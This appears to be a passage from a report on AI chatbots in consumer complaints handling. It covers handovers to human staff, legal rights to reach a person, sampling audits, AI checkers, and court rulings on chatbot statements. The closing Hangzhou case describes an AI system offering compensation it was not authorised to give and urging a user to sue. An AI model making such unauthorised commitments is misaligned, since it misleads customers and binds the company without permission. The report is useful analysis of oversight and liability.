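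Of the 11,069 chats that the AI system started, 65% were passed to a person. The researchers compared each chat with a similar one that a worker without the system handled from start to finish. In the table, a repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days.

| How the chat reached a person | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
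| The program found that the AI could not solve the problem | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The program detected frustration or doubt | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The supervisor stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| It never did | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Handovers for frustration tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's mood had worsened. The workers who took over these chats replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages, asked for less information and offered fewer solutions than in other handovers, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats could not be saved. Pay may also have contributed. The company paid for standard chats by volume, apparently without the quality bonus that applied to other chats, so workers had little to gain from spending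 longer with an angry customer.

The comparison probably overstates the harm from handing over late. Although the company chose workers at random, the chats that went wrong were not a random selection. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics but could not match them on how angry a customer would become. Some of the customers whose chats went wrong would have given a human worker a low rating too. Only 17% of all chats in the experiment received a rating.

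Even so, the results support using a count of failed exchanges rather than a frustration detector. At the bank, an exchange could count as failed when the customer repeats a point that the last reply did not address. Ms Hale would trigger a handover by mentioning the late transfer a second or third time, however politely. The bank could randomly assign chats to a limit of two or three failed exchanges and compare the results.

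Customers whose chats never reached a person gave much lower ratings than those whose chats did, but they came back no more often. The AI system therefore seems to have solved about as many problems as people did. This makes a low rating weak evidence that a reply was wrong, and a bank that used ratings to decide handovers would send its handlers many cases that the software had already settled.

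### Rights to reach a person

Spain has made access to a person a legal right. Its Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) bans firms from using answering machines or similar tools as the only way to get help. Under Article 8, a customer who phones or writes electronically can ask for a person at any moment, starting from the main menu, and that person must answer in real time. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor, who must take over during the same conversation. If that cannot happen within three minutes, the supervisor must contact the customer the same working day. The firm cannot cut a customer off because the wait is too long.

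Firms must attend to 95% of requests for a person "on average" in under three minutes. This wording could limit each wait or only the average. If only the average counts, a firm would comply even if 50 of 100 customers waited one minute and another 45 waited five, because those 95 waits average just under three minutes.

The law covers basic services such as energy, transport and telecoms, and large firms in other sectors, including firms based abroad that sell in Spain. Financial firms follow their own sector's rules first, with this law filling the gaps. Monlex (2026), a Spanish firm that advises businesses on the law, says that it took effect on 28 December 2025 and that companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt. (The preamble says six months, but the provision itself says twelve.)

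Article 8 requires a person, but not one who can grant a refund. Article 13 helps by requiring a reasoned answer to every point the customer has raised and ruling out generic replies. A letter that ignored Ms Hale's late transfer would not meet that requirement, even if a person had written it.

The United States has only proposals. The Keep Call Centers in America Act would require businesses to disclose at the start of a conversation that they are using AI, and would let the customer ask for an immediate transfer to a human in the United States, according to Senator Gallego's office's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025). Businesses would certify their compliance every year. The definitions in the U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) are broad enough to include written chats but cover only for-profit businesses, so a city council's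 chatbot would be excluded. The last action in the U.S. Senate record is the bill's introduction and referral to a committee on 29 July 2025.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US communications providers, has voted to consult on a narrower idea. Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative* reports that the proposal would let customers of those providers ask for an agent based in the United States. The head of one speech AI company objected that the extra cost would push firms towards more automation. He has a commercial interest, but the concern is reasonable if the final rules cover where human agents are based without covering software.

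The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that firms should tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and should have a person actively checking the agent's work. The guidance doesn't give customers a right to reach that person, but it warns firms not to make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights. A chatbot that keeps repeating itself when customers ask for a refund they are legally entitled to could well do that. The law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance is not legally binding, although the consumer law behind it is.

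Ms Hale's position is therefore weaker than a Spanish electricity customer's. Data protection law entitles her to human intervention if the refusal was a significant decision and solely automated, but she may struggle to prove either. The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked the FCA for clarity on "paths to human escalation".

### What the Better Business Bureau's reviews can show

Supporters of a right to reach a person can cite data from the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American non-profit that collects complaints and reviews about businesses. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook*, summarising the BBB's 2026 study, reports that the BBB has received nearly 20,000 reviews mentioning AI since 2023, and that over 90% of them were negative. Many reviewers felt ignored when they could not reach a person.

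| Year | Complaints about AI or automation | Reviews mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 22,351 | 3,840 |
| 2024 | 25,372 | 6,061 |
| 2025 | 33,809 | 6,631 |

The 90% figure could arise even if AI service failed far fewer than nine in ten customers, because people choose whether to write reviews, and those who got a quick refund from a chatbot have little reason to mention how it happened. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 customers are satisfied with a chatbot. If one in 900 of them writes a review mentioning AI, and one in ten of the 1,000 dissatisfied customers does so, there will be ten positive reviews and 100 negative ones, so 91% of the reviews will be negative.

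KRCU's summary also includes no figure for reviews that don't mention AI, and those reviews may be largely negative too. Complaints rose by about half between 2023 and 2025, but firms were using more AI during those years, so complaints per AI conversation could have risen or fallen.

The reviews are more useful as evidence of what dissatisfied customers object to, and one prominent objection is being unable to reach a person. The BBB advises businesses to offer a person "after a certain amount of time". This gives customers less than the Spanish law, which lets them ask for a person at the outset, but it may help those who would not think to ask.

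### What a good handover includes

If the bank's system had handed over Ms Hale's case on the day she wrote, the handler should have seen her original email first, because the system's summary left out the transfer. Below it, the handler would have needed the loan account, the transfer log, any messages the bank had already sent, the trigger for the handover, and the deadline of 29 June, which the handover does not extend. Any promise from the chatbot, such as a call by Friday, should have been at the top.

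With that record, the handler has no reason to ask Ms Hale for her loan number or her story again. Customers who have to repeat themselves may reasonably conclude that nobody read what they wrote. The bank may still have to check her identity before it moves money, and the handler can ask about anything the system did not cover, such as whether the fee left her short of money that week.

The handler also needs to be free to depart from the system's draft, for instance by granting a refund when the system has written a refusal, because otherwise the software is still making the decision.

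Once the handler takes over, the system should stop writing to the customer unless the handler tells it to resume. Otherwise, Ms Hale might receive a refund from the handler and a refusal from the chatbot on the same afternoon. The bank should also tell her who has her case and when to expect an answer. This matters most overnight, when the software can hand a case over but nobody is there to receive it. The bank needs somebody on call for cases involving a risk to life, but for a late fee it is enough to tell the customer, truthfully, that "a member of the lending team will reply by noon tomorrow".

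### When both sides use software

The triggers are all written as if a person is complaining. Ms Hale might instead have her own AI agent contact the bank's chatbot and argue for the refund while she is at work.

When a customer's AI agent is corresponding with the bank's automated system, the bank can hand the case to a person after three exchanges that add no new fact, document or offer. Frustration would not work as a trigger because the customer's agent may stay polite through 200 messages. A time limit would not work either, because the two programs could exchange those messages in minutes.

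An agent can also ask for a person in every case without any effort. If all 12,000 customers who now get automated replies had agents that did this, handovers at £12 each would cost the bank £144,000 a month. The bank might then be tempted to ignore requests from software, which would be unfair to customers who use an agent because they are ill, disabled or unsure of their English. Spain's Article 8 gives the consumer this right "on request" but does not say whether software may make the request for her. A workable compromise is to accept the agent's request but have the handler speak to Ms Hale herself, or to a person she has chosen.

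Settlement is riskier because the FCA's rules require the complainant to have indicated that she accepts the offer. If the chatbot offers £10 and her agent accepts within a second, whether that counts as her acceptance depends on what she authorised, and the bank cannot see her instructions. When an offer is below the amount she claimed, the bank should ask her to confirm it herself, perhaps by logging in to her account. Her agent could also log in if it has her password, so a phone call would be safer where more money is at stake.

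A disagreement between the two programs should pass to a handler when the records can't settle it. The transfer log can show when Ms Hale gave her instruction, but a handler has to decide whether £10 is fair compensation for the worry.

The hardest version is a dispute about what was said, when the agent's transcript contains an offer of £50 and the bank's copy does not. A handler could pay the £25 and perhaps satisfy Ms Hale that afternoon. The bank would still have to find out why the transcripts differ, because its chatbot may have made the same offer to other customers.

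## Auditing: measuring errors across thousands of responses

An audit checks an organisation's responses as a whole to estimate how many are wrong and in what way. A review of Ms Hale's case can establish that the bank should have refunded her £25, but not whether it made the same mistake with five other customers or 500.

| Check | Is it an audit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A manager re-reads Ms Hale's file | No | It covers one case |
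| Staff draw 300 automated replies at random and check each against the evidence | Yes | The 300 can stand for all 12,000 |
| Staff check every reply that customers contested | Only of contested replies | Customers who gave up are missing |
| The software supplier picks 300 replies to check | No | It could pick the easy ones |
| Software compares every reply with the policy | Only of agreement with the policy | Ms Hale's refusal would pass |

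The bank has to define an error before counting errors. Suppose a customer forgot to pay, and the system refused him a refund without searching the transfer log, so the outcome was right only by luck. Auditors should record this case under a separate heading, because counting it as an error would mix it with wrongful refusals, and ignoring it would hide a fault that could hurt other customers. In the figures below, a reply is wrong if it gives the customer the wrong outcome or leads her to drop a valid complaint.

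### Why few challenges can mean many errors

Most organisations already know how many customers challenge a reply and what share of those challenges succeed (the overturn rate). These figures cost almost nothing to collect. But a wrong reply is counted as an error only if the customer notices the mistake, challenges it and persuades whoever reviews it.

Here are two possible months at the invented bank.

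| | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies among 12,000 | 60 | 600 |
| Share of those customers who challenge | 20% | 2% |
| Successful challenges | 12 | 12 |
| Failed challenges, from customers with correct replies | 48 | 48 |
| Overturn rate | 20% | 20% |

The bank's managers would see the same figures in both months, although the second had ten times as many wrong replies. Most customers that month had resigned themselves to the answer.

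A high overturn rate can also mislead. In the first month, one in five challenges succeeds even though only one in 200 replies is wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to challenge.

The overturn rate also depends on who reconsiders the decision. *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple reversed 8 of the 370 account decisions that people appealed, about 2%. Apple may have been right nearly every time, or its reviewers may rarely disagree with their colleagues.

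### What platforms disclose about reversals

The largest public record of contested decisions comes from online platforms, which must publish figures under the EU's Digital Services Act. Since the Act began to apply, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million content decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

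Users contest very few of platforms' decisions. Platforms reported more than nine billion decisions in the first half of 2025 alone, according to a Greek account of the same figures, InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026). Even if all 165 million appeals had fallen in those six months, users would have contested fewer than 2% of the decisions. The 30% figure cannot be applied to the uncontested decisions, since many of them presumably removed spam whose senders had no grounds for appeal.

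Platforms used to choose their own reporting formats. The European Commission introduced a common template from 1 July 2025, and the first reports to use it appeared in February 2026. The template covers how many complaints each platform received and whether the platform upheld or reversed its decision, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, published on his personal website, adds up the reports for the second half of 2025. The largest platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, with very large differences between services.

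| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17,815,060 | Not disclosed |

The reversal rate depends on more than how often a platform makes mistakes, so Maynard is generous in calling it the closest thing the DSA provides to a self-graded error rate. SHEIN may remove too many listings by mistake, or it may restore almost anything when a seller objects. YouTube may make few mistakes, be reluctant to admit them, or get a lot of baseless complaints. It reported 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months, which fits the last explanation, though the threat of suspension could also deter users with a good case. The platforms report all these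 figures themselves and define complaints differently.

The way a company labels appeals can also distort the overturn rate. Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists 161 appeals. The company approved none, rejected two and classed 159 as invalid, so its overturn rate of 0% is based on two decisions.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Maynard finds that these bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that default rulings can produce such a high figure. The centre made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. It could examine the content in only 2,907 of them, and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of those. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those defaults as reversals would raise the overturn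 rate to 88%. If Maynard's 85.5% includes such defaults, it mostly measures how often platforms failed to supply the content.

Cases with missing records may also differ from those that can be reviewed. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, according to the German report *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. Appeals Centre Europe overturned only 35% of the suspensions it could examine across all platforms. A bank should likewise count the cases it loses for lack of records separately from those it loses because it was wrong.

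### What a sample of 300 replies can prove

Random sampling avoids the bias of relying on customers' challenges because it includes customers who never wrote back. Every reply must have the same chance of selection, so the auditor cannot just take the first 300 on a Monday.

Suppose that 1% of the bank's automated replies are wrong. Each reply the auditor draws then has a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that 299 in a row are all right is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if she checks 299 and finds no error, she can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. (The 95% describes the method: an auditor who always reasons this way will be wrong in no more than about one audit in 20.)

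An error rate below 1% could still mean almost 120 wrong replies a month. When a sample has no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of replies checked. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 replies and find no errors. At five minutes a reply, that would take 250 hours, compared with 25 hours for a 1% limit.

Suppose she finds six errors in 300 replies. Her best estimate is 2%, or 240 of the 12,000 replies, but chance affects which replies she drew. To find a plausible range for the true rate, she works out which rates could plausibly have produced six errors. A sample of 300 would contain six or more errors only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.7%, and six or fewer about 2.5% of the time if it were 4.3%. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 90 to 520 wrong replies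 a month.

This interval is too wide to show whether the bank meets a target of, say, 3%. With 24 errors in 1,200 replies, the estimate would still be 2%, but the interval would narrow to between 1.3% and 3%. Halving the interval's width means checking about four times as many replies. Precision depends far more on the number of replies checked than on their share of the total, so a sample of 300 would be almost as precise for a bank that sends a million replies as for one that sends 12,000.

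These calculations are correct only if auditors recognise every error they see. If they catch only 80%, finding six errors suggests that seven or eight are present, and finding none in a sample of 299 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.25%. Planted errors can be used to test auditors as well as handlers.

### Rare errors need their own samples

Fourteen customers whose transfers the bank had delayed got an automated reply explaining the late-fee policy. An auditor who samples 300 of the month's 12,000 automated replies has about a 70% chance of missing all 14. She could then report a low error rate without knowing about the fault.

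Suppose 120 of the month's automated replies were about late fees, including the 14 wrong ones. If she draws 60 of the 120 as a separate sample, she can expect to find seven of the wrong replies and will almost certainly find at least one. She must then weight the results, because her sample contains far more late-fee replies than a random one would.

| | Replies sent | Checked | Wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
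|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fees | 120 | 60 | 7 | 14 |
| Everything else | 11,880 | 240 | 4 | 198 |
| Total | 12,000 | 300 | 11 | 212 |

The weighted error rate is 212 out of 12,000, or 1.8%. Dividing 11 by 300 would give 3.7%, about twice as high.

The bank cannot do this for all 150 complaint categories, since 60 replies from each would come to 9,000. The best candidates are categories where a wrong reply does serious harm, such as fraud, or where the software or policy has just changed. The bank should also sample by complainant, for example by drawing extra replies to customers whose accounts already record a disability or a recent bereavement. It should count errors separately by severity, because a single reply that sends someone's savings to a fraudster matters more than 50 that get a date wrong, and an average would hide it.

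### Comparing error rates between groups

A bank with separate samples can also check whether some customers get worse answers. It will already have to identify vulnerable customers for the FCA's new complaints return. The regulator wants those figures to monitor outcomes for people at risk, according to MPA's *FCA streamlines complaints reporting for firms*.

Suppose auditors check 300 replies to vulnerable customers and 300 to others, and find 12 errors in the first group and six in the second. The error rates are 4% and 2%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to +4.7 percentage points, so the true rates may not differ. The bank would need to check about 1,140 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. If it compares 20 pairs of groups, it should expect about one to show a "significant" difference by chance.

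The groups may also complain about different things. Suppose the system gets 1% of fee complaints and 5% of transfer complaints wrong, whoever sends them. If four in five complaints from one group are about fees and the rest are about transfers, its error rate will be 1.8%. If another group has the opposite mix, its rate will be 4.2%. Comparing complaints on the same subject would show equal error rates for both groups. But the second group's overall error rate is still more than twice the first's, so the bank would still have a reason to fix its handling of transfers.

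### A second AI model as checker

Checking by hand is slow, so many developers use a second language model to judge the first one's output. The second model can read all 12,000 replies overnight, but it also makes mistakes. If the bank reports results based on the model's uncorrected judgments, they can be precise but wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when the judging model was substantially biased, none of the uncorrected 90% confidence intervals contained the true value.

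The remedy is to have people check a random subset and use the gap between their verdicts and the checker's to correct the total. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, prediction-powered inference, in *Science*, in 2023, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) records. In its simplest form:

corrected rate = checker's rate on all replies + (people's rate − checker's rate, both on the subset)

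Here the bank tries two checkers. People have examined the same 300 replies without seeing either checker's verdicts, and found six errors.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong among all 12,000 | 300 (2.5%) | 600 (5%) |
| Errors it found in the subset | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Correct replies it marked wrong in the subset | 2 | 10 |
| Correction | −0.3 points | −3 points |
| Corrected error rate | 2.2% | 2.0% |
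| Margin of error | ±1.2 points | ±2.2 points |

By the same rough formula, people alone would have given an estimate of 2% with a margin of ±1.6 points. Checker A narrows that margin to roughly what people alone could get by examining about 550 replies. Checker B widens it, because its many false alarms add more noise than information. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving a checker less weight when its verdicts match people's poorly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that PPI++ and two other corrections produced intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should.

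The subset must be random, because if people review only the replies that the checker has marked wrong, they will find its false alarms but never the errors it missed.

### How far checkers agree with people

The evidence closest to complaints handling is mixed. In the ServiceBench tests, the AI judge scored replies much as people did. But in the tests of an agent for distressed customers, automated scores were far less reliable on empathy than on objective criteria.

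As with risk flags, a single percentage can make a checker look better than it is when errors are rare. If 2% of replies are wrong, a program that approves every reply will agree with the experts 98% of the time without catching any errors. An auditor therefore needs the checker's precision and recall instead.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper, specialised judging models on marking tasks. The two kinds of model agreed with each other more than with human raters. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even with more time to reason. They may have applied the marking rules too literally, or the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. The raters also disagreed among themselves on some items, which may explain part of the gap.

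People who review only the verdicts the checker is unsure of can miss many of its errors. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tested three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model and found that each tended to assign a higher probability to its verdict when the verdict was wrong. Checking whether the steps in the model's written reasoning supported its conclusion gave better results. For the Qwen models, a correct verdict then scored higher than a wrong one 56–70% of the time, where 50% would be chance.

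EWOSA, the South Australian ombudsman, uses AI to help assess complaint handling against its quality assurance framework, and staff check and finalise each assessment. This division of labour is sensible, but EWOSA's published statement gives no figure for how often staff change the AI's assessment. A scheme like this could have staff assess a random tenth of cases before seeing the AI's version, which would measure both the AI's accuracy and its effect on staff's assessments.

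### When both models share a fault

A second opinion is less useful when it comes from a similar model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. The bank therefore gains less than it might expect by replacing one strong checker with another.

Adding more checkers also helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By a standard formula, ten judges with that correlation are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another when the evidence did not support that.

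Models can also make the same mistake because the bank gives them the same incomplete data. If the checking model is given only Ms Hale's loan account and the late-fee policy, it will approve the refusal of her complaint, whichever company built the model.

Suppose the checker marks none of the 12,000 replies as wrong, although 240 are. Human reviewers find six errors in their 300, so the corrected rate is 0% + (2% − 0%) = 2%. This estimate is correct, but it comes entirely from the human labels, and the bank still doesn't know which other replies are wrong. If the reviewers also work without the transfer log, they may miss the same errors, and the audit would then report a rate near zero. Human labels are therefore useful only if the reviewers can see evidence that the checker did not have.

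### Testing again after every change

An audit result applies only to the system that wrote the replies. Suppose the supplier updates the model halfway through the month, and the auditor's 300 replies include 150 from each version. Even if none of the second 150 is wrong, she can conclude only that the new version's error rate is below about 2%. The same problem arises when the bank rewrites the model's instructions or changes its fee policy.

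Before a change goes live, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same set of closed cases with known correct outcomes. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 500 wrong. The new one corrects 12 of those but makes seven new errors, leaving 15. The total has fallen by a quarter, but if the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The new errors deserve more attention than the total. If all seven concern bereaved customers, the bank should not release the update.

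When fee policy changes, staff have to review the test set's answers before reusing them, because some of the correct outcomes will have changed. Developers who keep adjusting instructions until the system passes the same 500 cases may improve performance only on those cases, so the bank should keep some hidden from them. It should then sample live replies soon after release, because the old cases cannot include a problem that first appears in the new system.

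The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice. Some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes others that relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them, and one that had to redesign its product when the supplier retired the model. Firms with better practices managed their suppliers so that they could plan for updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that the examples create no new requirements.

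In one of the better examples, a firm that used AI to improve its replies to complaints tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it, and they found it clearer. This is worth doing, but consumers can judge only whether they understand a reply. A clearly worded refusal of Ms Hale's claim would pass this test even though the decision was wrong.

Through AI Live Testing, the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, also help firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers work out how to evaluate the system, monitor it in use and manage its risks. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) describes one method under exploration as "output-driven validation", which appears to mean judging a system by what it produces. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group, and MPA lists complaints handling among that group's uses of AI.

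A second group of eight firms, including Barclays and UBS, began testing in April 2026 and is due to finish by the end of the year. The FCA lists payments and money-laundering checks among their uses, but not complaints. It plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, the scheme offers no public evidence of how accurate any firm's complaint replies are.

### What an outside auditor needs to see

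An outside auditor should draw her own sample, so she needs a complete list of the responses the bank sent, contested or not. She can check it by comparing the number of entries with the number of messages that left the bank's mail system. She should also sample messages that the software classified as general questions, because complaints misclassified this way will be missing from the list.

For each reply she selects, she needs the case record and access to the original sources, including the transfer log. To check the bank's own audit, she needs its definition of an error, the human reviewers' verdicts alongside the checker's, and the dates of every change to the model, instructions or policy. National Law Review reports that the FCA found gaps in auditability and documentation at firms without a structured approach to testing.

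Large platforms must already undergo outside audits under the DSA. In KPMG's comparison of the reports, the duties on content moderation received the most negative opinions, especially the one on internal complaint handling. These opinions are evidence that the auditors were willing to criticise the process, but they assess compliance with a legal duty, not how many complaints the platforms decided wrongly. Scott and Jahangir (2026) make a similar point about safety in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, where they write that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe online.

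A bank's auditor should also be able to phone some of the customers who never replied. She might ask 100 of them whether the answer dealt with their complaint and whether they knew they could take it further. Their answers would help her distinguish satisfied customers from those who had given up, though they would not prove who was right about the fee.

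## Accountability: who answers for a wrong response and how it is put right

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here, the actor is the bank or one of its staff, and the forum could be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. An audit can show that 240 of a month's automated replies were wrong without obliging anyone to explain them.

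Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress. He wrote about public bodies, but his definition also works for a bank. It excludes several things that organisations call accountability.

| What happens | Is it accountability? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The bank publishes a statement about its use of AI | No | No particular forum examines it |
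| The bank asks a customer panel about a planned chatbot | No | The panel advises beforehand and judges nothing afterwards |
| A manager can switch the chatbot off | Not by itself | She has control, but nobody has to explain anything to her |
| The chatbot writes "I take full responsibility" | No | It has no money, job or licence to lose |
| The handler justifies a refusal to her manager | Yes, inside the bank | The manager can question, judge and discipline her |
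| The bank justifies a refusal to the ombudsman | Yes | The ombudsman can question the bank and make an award against it |

Accountability also differs from responsibility for a task and from legal liability. Ms Hale's handler was responsible for checking the draft, while the bank is liable for the £25. If the bank refunds the fee as goodwill and closes the file, it has settled that liability without accounting for the fault. If it rightly refuses a refund to a customer who forgot to pay, it owes him nothing but must still justify the refusal if he goes to the ombudsman.

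Several people contributed to the wrong refusal of Ms Hale's claim. Somebody left the transfer log out of the drafting system, nobody withdrew the draft when the analyst's finding arrived, and the handler approved it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its most senior person, or any member for everything, or each person for their own part. Holding the whole organisation to account serves Ms Hale best, because she doesn't have to work out who made the mistake. If the bank wants to prevent a repeat, it needs to hold each person to account for their own part.

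### What naming a handler achieves

If a bank puts the approving handler's name on every reply, that may not settle who should answer for a wrong one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

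One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have cooled the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut the reactor down. Press coverage still focused on human error.

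Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them hid the role of the people who had designed the control room and set the working conditions. She chose her cases to illustrate this pattern, so they do not show how often it occurs.

Ms Hale's handler was in a similar position. The handler's screen showed the summary and the draft but no transfer log, and she could not change the drafting system. If the bank also expects her to approve a draft every 30 seconds, printing her name on the letter exposes her to blame for errors she has no means of preventing. It would be fair to hold a handler to account for ignoring the log if she had it open, had time to read it and could grant the refund.

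The bank can still name a handler as the contact. For accountability, its internal record should also name the manager who decided what handlers see on screen and how many drafts each must approve. No handler was responsible for the 12,000 automated replies, so the manager who authorised them must answer for them.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on the day in November 2022 that their grandmother died. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee said the airline had noted the problem so that it could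 update the chatbot, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). To prove negligent misrepresentation, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why.

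The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada's argument in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is the tribunal's paraphrase. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

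He awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages appear to contain two C$10 errors, both at Moffatt's expense, so decisions made by people need checking too. The two fares in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the reduced outbound fare should be C$464.23, not C$474.23. Correcting both errors would bring the damages to C$670.88.

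The case is a weak precedent. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me*, and Rivers decided this one on documents alone. The airline supplied no evidence about how its chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it relied on. A company with clear terms and proof of careful testing could defend itself better. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says that the ruling does not bind courts in England and Wales, but that they are likely to approach a similar dispute in much the same way.

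### Later rulings on chatbot statements

A higher court has since rejected stronger arguments. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose chatbot had wrongly told a user that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic surgery. The claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment, which covers several defences that a bank might also try.

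Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell why it had given a particular answer. The court replied that the company had set the chatbot's limits and could influence what it told customers. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers with an added instruction and a keyword filter, which showed it could have done so earlier. Aesthetify also pointed out that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate material from the company, but the court still held Aesthetify responsible. The court answered the argument that users know AI makes mistakes by saying that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers.

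The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter, but the case was not about compensating customers. The judges left open whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the false answer with a loaded question. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the judgment was not final in June and that an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice was allowed.

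DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving towards holding companies liable for chatbots on their own websites without proof of carelessness, which is effectively strict liability. That would go further than *Moffatt*, where the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States. But California's AB 316 bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", although they can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

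A court in China reached a different result. A man named Liang used an AI system to look up a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he challenged it, the system offered to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. The news site Sixth Tone reports that he claimed nearly 10,000 yuan from the developer, and that the Hangzhou Internet Court found the developer had not authorised the system to make commitments on its behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach as fault-based and reports that the judgment is final.

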